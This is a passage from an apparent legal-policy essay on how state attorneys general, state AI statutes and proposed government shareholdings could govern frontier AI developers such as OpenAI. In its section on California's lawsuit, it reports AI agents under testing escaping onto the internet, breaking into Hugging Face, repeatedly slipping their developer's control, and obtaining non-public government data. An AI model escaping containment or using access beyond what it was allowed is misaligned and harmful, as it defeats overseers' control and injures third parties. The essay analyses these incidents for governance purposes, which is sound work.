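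Later cases extended the idea from pollution to economic harm. In 1923 the Supreme Court accepted that Pennsylvania could sue to keep natural gas flowing from West Virginia, and in 1945 it let Georgia sue over railway freight rates. The US Supreme Court's *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982) drew these cases together. Federal law required apple growers in Virginia to prefer American workers, including Puerto Ricans, over temporary foreign ones. Puerto Rico alleged that the growers had turned away or quickly dismissed most of the Puerto Ricans who came for the 1978 harvest. Only 787 jobs were at stake, in a population of nearly 3 million, and the trial judge thought this was too few. The Supreme Court let the case proceed and set out what a state must show:

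- It has an interest of its own, and is not just lending its name to particular people who could sue for themselves.
- That interest can be the health and well-being, physical or economic, of its residents in general. It can also be their fair share of the benefits of the federal system.
- The harm affects a substantial enough part of the population. There is no minimum number, and indirect effects count.

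The Court added that it helps if the harm is one that the state would probably try to address by passing a law.

An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would easily meet this test once it had happened. A threatened attack is a harder case because the state's interest must still be concrete enough to create what the Court called an "actual controversy", and Georgia's trees were already dying when it sued. If Ohio's attorney general asked a federal court to stop the release of a model, the developer would argue that the state's claim depends on the same kind of chain of guesses that defeated the claimants in *Clapper*.

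Ohio could point to *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a group of states challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. The Court wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". But Massachusetts had already lost some of its coast to rising seas. A state that AI had not yet harmed would probably not have a good chance of being allowed to sue, though it would have a better chance than one of its residents.

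*Parens patriae* gives a state only the right to sue. The state must still show that the defendant broke some law, and Puerto Rico relied on federal employment statutes. An attorney general could therefore argue that mass automation had damaged the state's economy, but would lose if the automation was lawful. The state also cannot always recover damages. In a 1972 antitrust case, the Supreme Court refused to let Hawaii collect damages for harm to its general economy. Four years later, Congress gave attorneys general a right to sue for their residents' antitrust losses, and it could create a similar right for harms from AI.

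### California's suit against OpenAI

A state that sues in its own courts does not have to satisfy Article III. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on behalf of the state's people. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it.

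Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Georgia complained of this kind of wrong in 1907. Its lawyers explained that a government has to bring the case because an individual can sue over a special injury of their own, but not over a public nuisance as such.

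*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A private claimant who made this argument in federal court would have to overcome *Clapper*, which held that spending money to guard against a hypothetical danger does not create standing. A state suing in its own court avoids that problem. If Attorney General Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models before anyone else suffers a break-in.

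The money is harder to predict. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be

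80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

But judges have some freedom to decide what counts as a violation, and in consumer cases they have sometimes counted each misleading message as a separate violation. A million such messages would cost one defendant $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. No court has ruled yet. A judge might ask whether a break-in at one company, which can sue for its own losses, shows a danger to the public. Bonta argues that the same faults could put critical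 infrastructure at risk, and he cites break-ins at other organisations.

### Statutes that only the state can enforce

Nuisance law requires a court to decide after the fact what a careful developer would have done. A few state legislatures have tried to specify this in advance. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

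California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The table compares the penalties under both laws with those under the Unfair Competition Law.

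| Law | In force | Who can sue for penalties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), as enacted | 1 January 2026 | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | From 1 January 2027 | The attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Unfair Competition Law (California) | Long established | The attorney general and some other public lawyers | $2,500 per violation |

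These sums are tiny for a large developer. For the smallest company with the full duties under SB 53, the maximum penalty is

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

For a hypothetical company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.0025 percent of revenue, or about 13 minutes of sales. The $2 billion safeguard in the earlier example costs as much as 2,000 maximum penalties. A developer that cared only about fines would sometimes find it cheaper to break the law.

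The penalties are less absurd if SB 53 is meant to produce information. A developer breaks the law by failing to publish its plan, misdescribing its risks or not following the plan, whether or not anyone gets hurt. An attorney general can therefore act before an accident, and can use the published plan as evidence in a bigger case. But the law offers victims no compensation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that after the technology industry lobbied them, lawmakers weakened the bill by dropping provisions on safety and liability.

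Neither of Bonta's two claims against OpenAI rests directly on SB 53. One reason may be that the Hugging Face attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The older laws also let him ask for profits and for changes to OpenAI's testing. SB 53 could still support his case, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. New York has no comparable law to enforce until January 2027.

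The federal government may displace these laws before anyone has tested them properly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law alone, so the order can succeed only through the courts or Congress. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that in late September 2026, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign another batch of AI bills, the heads of the largest AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation.

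If Congress did overrule the states, their attorneys general could not sue the federal government as *parens patriae*. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Snapp* that the United States, not the state, represents citizens in their dealings with the federal government. However, a statute that cancelled only laws written for AI would leave nuisance and unfair competition law in place, and Bonta's suit could continue.

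### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general have had more influence over OpenAI through charity law than through any statute about AI. A charity has a purpose but no owners to enforce it, so the law gives that job to the state. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general therefore represents the charity's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". In principle, this includes foreigners and people not yet born, whom *parens patriae* largely leaves out.

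In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer oversee. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and coordinated it with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, who supervises charities that hold assets in his state. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. She wanted the safety mission to come before profit, and the nonprofit to keep control and get a fair share of the business.

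People outside government could only ask the attorneys general to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about its mission. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the original plan that spring and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

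Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) on 27 October 2025. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object either. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with a 26 percent stake in the business, worth about $130 billion at the time. It controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through that stake. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or let other shareholders vote on directors.

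On safety, OpenAI agreed to the following:

- When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
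- OpenAI must warn Bonta before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The rule about the mission is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware law ordinarily requires of a public benefit corporation. An OpenAI director who voted to release a dangerous model to spare investors the cost of a delay would break the company's charter.

The memorandum also requires members of a foundation committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior managers four times a year. The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its power over directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to examine such a change at OpenAI's expense.

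### Weaknesses of the settlement

The foundation is supposed to control the company, but many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals. She also thought it was hard for directors on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI promised to train these directors every year in their separate duties, and that within a year at least one foundation director besides Kolter would not sit on the company's board.

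Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote, which meets Delaware's condition. California's memorandum requires a "current" foundation director to serve only at the foundation, so a lawyer reading it strictly could argue that a new director does not count.

*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out another weakness. Most of OpenAI's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whether a director has an interest that could compromise their judgment. The article considers the new conditions weaker than the nonprofit's former control, which in theory kept decisions free from profit pressure. It also notes that OpenAI had a string of scandals under the old structure.

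To halt a release, the committee has to step in and overrule the chief executive or his delegate. Under OpenAI's internal rules, an advisory group assesses each model and one of those two decides whether it is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. Bonta cannot halt a release under the memorandum, and OpenAI does not have to tell him about one in advance, even if its safety staff fear the model. The 21-day notice covers changes to the company's structure, such as moving its headquarters to Texas.

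If OpenAI breaks the agreement, Bonta can sue in the San Francisco Superior Court, whose authority both sides have accepted. The memorandum sets no penalty, so he would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it promised. Such an order should be fairly easy to get for a missed notice or a cancelled meeting, but it would be much harder to get for the promise to "undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", because almost any measure would satisfy it.

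He also reserved all his rights under charity law, and his agreement not to object depends on the accuracy of the information OpenAI gave him. If OpenAI misled him, he could try to reopen the whole transaction. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Jennings's published conditions include advance notice of significant changes in governance but no procedure for a breach, so she would presumably rely on Delaware's general law of charities to enforce them.

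### When a private person can enforce a charity's purpose

Elon Musk tried to do through a private lawsuit what the attorneys general had done by negotiation. As a rule, only the attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose. The main exceptions are the charity's own directors and people with a special interest, such as a donor who attached conditions to a gift. A member of the public who expects to benefit from AI has no such interest. Musk had a better argument than most people because he had given OpenAI $38 million. He claimed its leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He asked for damages, the removal of Sam Altman, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

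On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims the same day. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He said that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. The jury found that any harm to him came before the cutoff dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

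Musk announced an appeal. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that his company xAI has taken a separate trade secrets case against OpenAI to the same appeals court.

Musk's case against OpenAI reflects poorly on private enforcement. Few people have his money or his history with OpenAI, and even he never got a decision on the main question. California's attorney general generally has ten years to bring a claim of this kind. Musk also owned a rival company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. His claim could still be true, but a rival may want an outcome that damages OpenAI more than it helps the public.

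### Elections, budgets and expertise

An elected official may be reluctant to hurt an industry that pays for the state's services. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it connected with Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state deficit of billions of dollars into a surplus. The same concern appears in the memorandum. Its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California, which does nothing to protect humanity from a dangerous model, and its preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue.

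Bonta sued anyway, which is reasonable evidence that the money had not captured his office. Elections can also push an attorney general towards cases that attract attention. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to harm themselves. These allegations are serious, but they concern harm to living voters. People not yet born cannot vote, and nobody can oblige an attorney general to act on a risk that may not materialise for 20 years.

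Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Eight of Bonta's lawyers signed the complaint against OpenAI, which employs some of the best-paid engineers in the world. The outside help that Jennings hired was legal and financial, and the experts OpenAI must pay for under the memorandum review changes of structure; they do not test models. Bonta also depends heavily on what OpenAI tells him. The company reported the 80 incidents, and he complains that its lack of transparency hides the true extent of the danger.

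Attorneys general can partly make up for this with subpoenas and expert witnesses, though a subpoena is useful only to an official who already suspects something. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A judge could also appoint someone to inspect OpenAI's testing, as the Vanderbilt professor inspected the smelters.

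Frazier (2026), in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, proposes a website where people could tell attorneys general about their experiences with AI products, ideally run by all 50 states through the National Association of Attorneys General. Officials would learn about fraud and faulty products sooner. They would also learn how people actually use AI, which Frazier thinks would make them less likely to act on sensational news stories. He wants the site to collect good experiences as well as complaints, and to be separate from existing hotlines so that people know where to go.

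Frazier admits that the people who respond may not be typical, and that states would have to filter out fake reports and protect people's privacy. The idea seems well suited to small losses spread over many people. A thousand similar complaints about an AI investment scheme could justify a lawsuit that none of the victims would bring. It would do much less about catastrophic risk, because people cannot report flaws in test environments they have never seen. Hugging Face could have reported the July attack only once it was under way.

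### Residents, outsiders and companies without a charity

Under *parens patriae*, an attorney general acts for the residents of one state. Holmes accepted in 1907 that Georgia's insistence on its rights might bring disaster to people outside the state. With AI, the interests of residents and outsiders often coincide. Bonta's complaint cites an incident in which OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, and an order to contain those models would protect Australians as well as Californians. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also expect the way California applies SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world.

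The interests of a state's residents and people abroad conflict when there is money or risk to divide between them. An attorney general who wins a large penalty has no duty to share it with foreign victims, and might be content for a dangerous project to move to another country. The power to oversee charities has a wider purpose, but Bonta's suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, so any penalty the foundation paid would come out of money that is supposed to benefit humanity.

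Most frontier developers are not controlled by a charity. Google and Meta are ordinary companies with shareholders, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that the company and some of its shareholders can enforce. Jennings and Bonta could bargain with OpenAI because it needed them not to object to a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars. No other large US developer has needed this from an attorney general, so attorneys general have not been able to demand that those developers let their safety committees halt a release.

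A legislature could change this by letting attorneys general enforce the stated purpose of any public benefit corporation. Delaware would be the obvious place to start, but it might hesitate because companies that disliked the law could incorporate in another state. Even with such a law, an attorney general would have to overcome judges' deference to directors, and would usually learn of a decision only after the board had made it.

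## The view that government should own shares or appoint directors

A government that owned voting shares in a frontier developer could help choose its directors. A law could also let the government appoint a director without owning shares, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested adding one or two such directors to a well-designed board. Either way, a public representative would take part in decisions that an attorney general usually hears about afterwards. In 2026, several American politicians and AI executives also proposed that the public own part of these companies.

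### The case for a vote inside the company

Suppose a board is deciding whether to release a model that its own testers think could help somebody attack a water supply. A government-appointed director could read the test results, question the testers and vote to wait, without having to prove an injury or an imminent attack in court. Any director with a duty to the public could do the same, but founders and investors would not choose the government's director. Staff could still threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they could not force the government to appoint somebody more agreeable.

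A board seat would give a government more access to information than shares would. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as directors, while shareholders must justify each request and see much less. A government with a large stake but no director would know little more about an unreleased model than a pension fund that owns shares in the company.

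Supporters also argue from fairness. In a statement from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argued that because AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, the public should share the wealth from AI and have "the ability to slow it down". Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, contend that critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes. Fortune (2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 wanted the government to take half of AI companies' stock for a public fund. It is unclear how many wanted a say over AI and how many wanted the money.

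However, officials rather than the public would cast the votes. According to *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a post on the international economic law blog IELP, public ownership would probably bring strong bureaucratic oversight, but that oversight is unlikely to amount to democratic control.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would transfer a 50% stake in every large AI company to a federal fund and let a new commission vote the shares.

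The bill applies to any company whose yearly receipts from AI exceed $200 million. Four kinds of business count:

- running large AI data centres;
- making the chips and other hardware used in them;
- developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53;
- researching or making advanced robots.

This definition covers Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is based on revenue rather than risk, so it excludes a laboratory that trains a dangerous model but sells little.

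A company with other businesses, such as Google or Meta, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the government would take half of the AI business only. Ninety days is very little time to divide a company that uses AI in most of its products. A covered company also could not share a director with an organisation outside the AI industry, so OpenAI would presumably have to end the overlap between its board and the OpenAI Foundation's. That overlap is one of the weaknesses of OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general. On a strict reading, the foundation might also have to give up its controlling shares.

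The companies would pay the tax in new stock. A company with 100 shares could not simply hand over 50 of them. It would have to create another 100 and give them all to the government, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, explains. If N shares exist and the company issues x more, the government owns half when

x ÷ (N + x) = 1/2, so x = N.

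Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. The company would have to match any later issue of stock, including stock for employees, so the public's half would not shrink. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent.

The Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. Its seven members would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The bill provides for a chair and vice-chair, and reserves seats for people from labour, public fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Members, their spouses and their dependants could not own shares in the companies. Nobody could join the commission within two years of working for a covered company, or work for one within five years of leaving.

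The president would nominate the members, subject to the Senate's approval, but only from lists that congressional leaders write. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader writes four of the lists and the Speaker of the House writes the other three, so a party that controlled both houses would write all seven. Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan, but the bill requires the leaders to consult senior members of both parties for only five of the seven seats, and it does not require anyone's agreement.

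The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection might not last, because the US Supreme Court has struck down similar protection for the heads of some other agencies.

In managing the fund, the commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them, so the commission could cite public safety to delay a dangerous model, or financial solvency to release the same model because the company was running out of money. The list does not mention people abroad or future generations, although a safer model would usually protect them too.

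The commission would elect as many representatives to each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors would have to advance the five goals, even if this hurt the company's finances, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The same protection would also cover decisions by the whole board. By contrast, Delaware law only permits the directors of a public benefit corporation to put outsiders first.

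Outsiders would still learn little about what happened in the boardroom. The commission would publish its shareholder votes every quarter and report each year on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, leaving out confidential business information. But another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so read literally, the yearly report would cover nobody. This looks like a drafting mistake and would be easy to correct.

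Finally, the bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could begin by paying every American more than $1,000 a year. With a population of about 340 million, the sum is

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,029.

An authorisation does not release any money, so Congress would have to approve the spending separately. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from the companies' dividends. If they paid out 0.5 percent of their value a year (an invented figure, but plausible for fast-growing firms), each person would get about $103. The bill does not clearly forbid the commission from selling shares to make up the difference, but every sale would leave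 the public with fewer votes.

### Counting the votes

Suppose a company's shareholders have 100 votes and its founders hold 50.1 of them, roughly as at Anthropic. The company then issues new shares with another 100 votes and gives them all to the commission:

- the founders have 50.1 ÷ 200 = 25.05 percent;
- the other private shareholders have 49.9 ÷ 200 = 24.95 percent;
- the commission has 100 ÷ 200 = 50 percent.

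The founders, who could previously win any general vote alone, could now only tie with the commission, even if every other private shareholder voted with them. The commission could therefore block any resolution that needed a majority. It could pass one if a single other shareholder voted with it or didn't vote, and since some shareholders nearly always fail to vote, it would usually win.

The calculation assumes that the new shares carry as many votes as all the old ones together. The bill tries to ensure this by making the company match each class of share. Without that rule, a company could pay in shares with few votes. Imagine a company with 10 founders' shares carrying ten votes each and 90 ordinary shares carrying one vote each. If the government received 100 ordinary shares, it would own half of the company but have only

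100 ÷ (100 + 90 + 100) ≈ 34.5 percent

of the votes, the same as the founders. If it received 10 founders' shares and 90 ordinary ones, it would have 190 votes out of 380, which is half.

The bill is intended to make AI safer, but it could weaken two bodies with the same purpose, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation. Both choose directors through special classes of shares, and the commission would receive half of each class. If it split the votes of the class equally with the existing holder, neither the trust nor the foundation could fill a seat without the commission's agreement. This would also give a public body some control over them. The companies' lawyers would probably dispute this reading.

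The bill does not guarantee the government the "equal board representation" that PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported it would get before the bill appeared. In most board elections the candidates with the most votes win, so a shareholder with half the votes can fill every contested seat if the other shareholders are divided. If the others unite, the election is tied and the sitting directors normally stay. The commission could therefore get all the seats or none.

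A 5 percent stake blocks nothing on its own. If the founders' 50.1 percent came from ordinary shares, and the company issued enough new ones to give the government 5 percent, the founders would fall to

50.1% × 0.95 ≈ 47.6%.

The government could then decide a vote in which all the other shareholders opposed the founders. This would not work at Anthropic, where the founders keep 50.1 percent of the general vote no matter how many ordinary shares exist, so 5 percent of the ordinary shares would carry only about 2.5 percent of that vote. At OpenAI, ordinary shareholders do not elect the directors.

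A golden share lets the government veto listed decisions, regardless of how much of the company the share represents. The US government has one in U.S. Steel that covers plant closures and other decisions, according to Straight Arrow News' *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. In an AI company, the list could include releasing a model above a set level of danger, selling the business or abolishing the safety committee. The founders could not outvote the veto. But it would not cover decisions missing from the list, such as using a dangerous model inside the company without releasing it. The government also could not use a veto to make the company buy the $2 billion safeguard from the earlier example.

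One public director on a board of seven would need three allies to win a vote. But the director would hear about dangers that nobody had thought to list in advance. A law could combine this access with a veto by requiring the public director's consent to certain decisions.

### OpenAI's 5 percent and other small stakes

In July 2026, OpenAI was considering giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, according to *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026). At the company's valuation of $852 billion, the stake was worth $42.6 billion. Investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (Nairametrics, 2026). At that valuation, the same stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each American. If the government paid out 5 percent of that value annually, each American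 would receive about $9 a year.

Sam Altman wanted the other large US developers to contribute 5 percent each to a fund like Alaska's, which shares the state's oil wealth with its residents. Straight Arrow News reported that none had said whether they would, and that the fund would probably need an act of Congress. Altman first raised the idea with President Trump in 2025, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). His earlier suggestion of public ownership did not include the board seats that Sanders wanted.

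Trump's officials disagreed about who should get the money. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI shares to go into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by the state. As Semafor describes them, neither option would give anyone a vote on how a company develops AI.

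In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests that governments could hold small non-voting stakes in developers that benefit from public computing power, contracts or energy support. They could also hold warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at an agreed price. The returns could pay for retraining or for AI in schools. He thinks companies might welcome this because it would give them more legitimacy with a distrustful public.

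None of these proposals has become law. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed in mid-August that Sanders's bill had one sponsor and had not moved since it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027 if it did not pass before the current session ended, and Trump could veto it. On 25 November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described OpenAI's 5 percent only as something Altman had discussed.

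Government shareholding in general has grown quickly. By December 2026 the Trump administration had stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute cited in CBS News's *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump had said he was open to a stake in Nvidia but had announced no plan. The largest existing investment, about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, did not include a board seat.

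Some supporters of public ownership distrust voluntary schemes. The LPE Project, which publishes left-leaning work on law and political economy, favours a compulsory tax and warns that politicians and companies could co-opt the idea. It points out that Altman told Sanders he agreed with some public ownership, though not 50 percent, and that Altman and Trump soon indicated that the administration was preparing a voluntary scheme. A company that volunteers shares can set their terms, and it has little reason to include voting rights.

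### Sharing profits and controlling risks

The Sanders bill quotes Anthropic as proposing a fund to "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably". These are separate tasks. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Wu (2026) asks which kinds of ownership redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. Applying this distinction to the designs above gives roughly the following result.

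| Design | Public share of profits | Public votes | What the government could stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half | Half, if the new shares match every class | Any shareholder resolution that needs a majority |
| 5 percent of OpenAI in ordinary shares | 5 percent | None on the choice of directors | Nothing |
| Small non-voting stake | A few percent | None | Nothing |
| Golden share with no claim on profits | None | None, but a veto | The decisions on its list |
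| One public director out of seven | None | One vote on the board | Nothing |

A special tax could also share profits without changing ownership. Chivers notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed taxing AI firms to pay for a universal basic income.

Profit-sharing would help some of the people whom private law does not protect. A translator who loses a job to AI, for example, would receive the same payment as everyone else, though even $1,000 a year would replace only 2 percent of a $50,000 salary. Future Americans would benefit if the fund kept its shares and paid out only the income, but people abroad would get nothing.

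The money does not make a dangerous model safer, and it is poor insurance against a catastrophe. If a developer's model caused a disaster, its share price would collapse, so the fund would lose value just when people needed the money. The public would also own half of the company that victims sued, so every $10 billion in damages would reduce the value of the public's shares by about $5 billion.

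A government can also have control without a share of the profits. A director or a golden share could stop the release of a model without earning the public anything, and that would be enough for a government whose only aim was safety. The Sanders bill pursues both safety and public income, and these aims can conflict because a vote to delay a profitable model reduces the income available for the next year's payments.

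### Whether a part-owner would regulate less strictly

Mukunda (2026) argues in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers* that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a reason to protect the company. He relies on the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory that an industry tends, over time, to acquire its own regulation and have it run for the industry's benefit. Mukunda thinks this regulatory capture is much more likely when the industry asked for the arrangement, and OpenAI offered its shares before the government requested them.

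The government influences which models OpenAI can release, and Mukunda argues that as a shareholder it would also gain when a release raised the share price. Once the shares traded publicly, anyone with a phone could check the price every day, but nobody can check daily whether a regulator is doing a good job. He argues that voters would blame politicians if the price fell, and the United States holds major elections every two years. He gives the example of the federal loan office that backed both Tesla, which succeeded, and Solyndra, a solar company that failed. Solyndra became a major line of attack in the 2012 election, while Tesla's success made little political difference.

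The Intel stake shows how visible such losses can be. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reported that the holding had reached $61 billion before a sell-off reduced it to about $41 billion. The government had invested $8.9 billion, so it was still far ahead, but an opponent could accuse it of losing $20 billion in a few weeks.

Mukunda also suspects that OpenAI wants the government to have too much at stake to let it fail. The company lost about $21 billion from its operations in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, and had promised to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) prefers other methods because ownership "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest", though it does not oppose public stock outright. The Sanders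 bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. Congress could still rescue one with other money, and would have more reason to if the failure also reduced payments to voters.

A government already gains from a company's profits through tax. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, it takes $21 from every $100 of taxable profit. A shareholder with 5 percent has a claim on another $3.95 of the remaining $79, which brings the total to about $25. With half the shares, the government's claim is

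$21 + $79 × 50% = $60.50.

On this simplified calculation, OpenAI's offer adds fairly little to the government's existing interest, while the Sanders bill nearly triples it. Ordinary tax also gives officials less reason to favour one industry, because it falls on all of them. Mukunda objects that the 50 percent plan would give officials a reason to favour AI, because the government would own half of every large AI company and of nothing else.

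A large government stake need not lead to a bad decision, but the danger is greatest when officials also tend to discount unlikely or foreign harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a model would cut the developer's value by $10 billion but prevent $20 billion in expected harm. A government with half the shares would lose $5 billion, so it would still order the delay if it counted all the harm. But half of the harm might fall abroad, and officials might discount the rest by 60 percent because it may never happen. They would then count only $4 billion in harm and allow the release. With a 5 percent stake, the government would lose only $0.5 billion, and the same officials would order the delay.

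Stigler's theory applies whether or not the government owns shares. A company with billions at stake can afford to lobby every year, while each member of the public has too little at stake to do the same. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Fifteen described companies influencing the policy agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Companies can do all of this without giving the government shares. Because the findings are expert opinions, they don't establish how far industry changed any rule, but they suggest that refusing OpenAI's offer would not by itself keep regulators independent.

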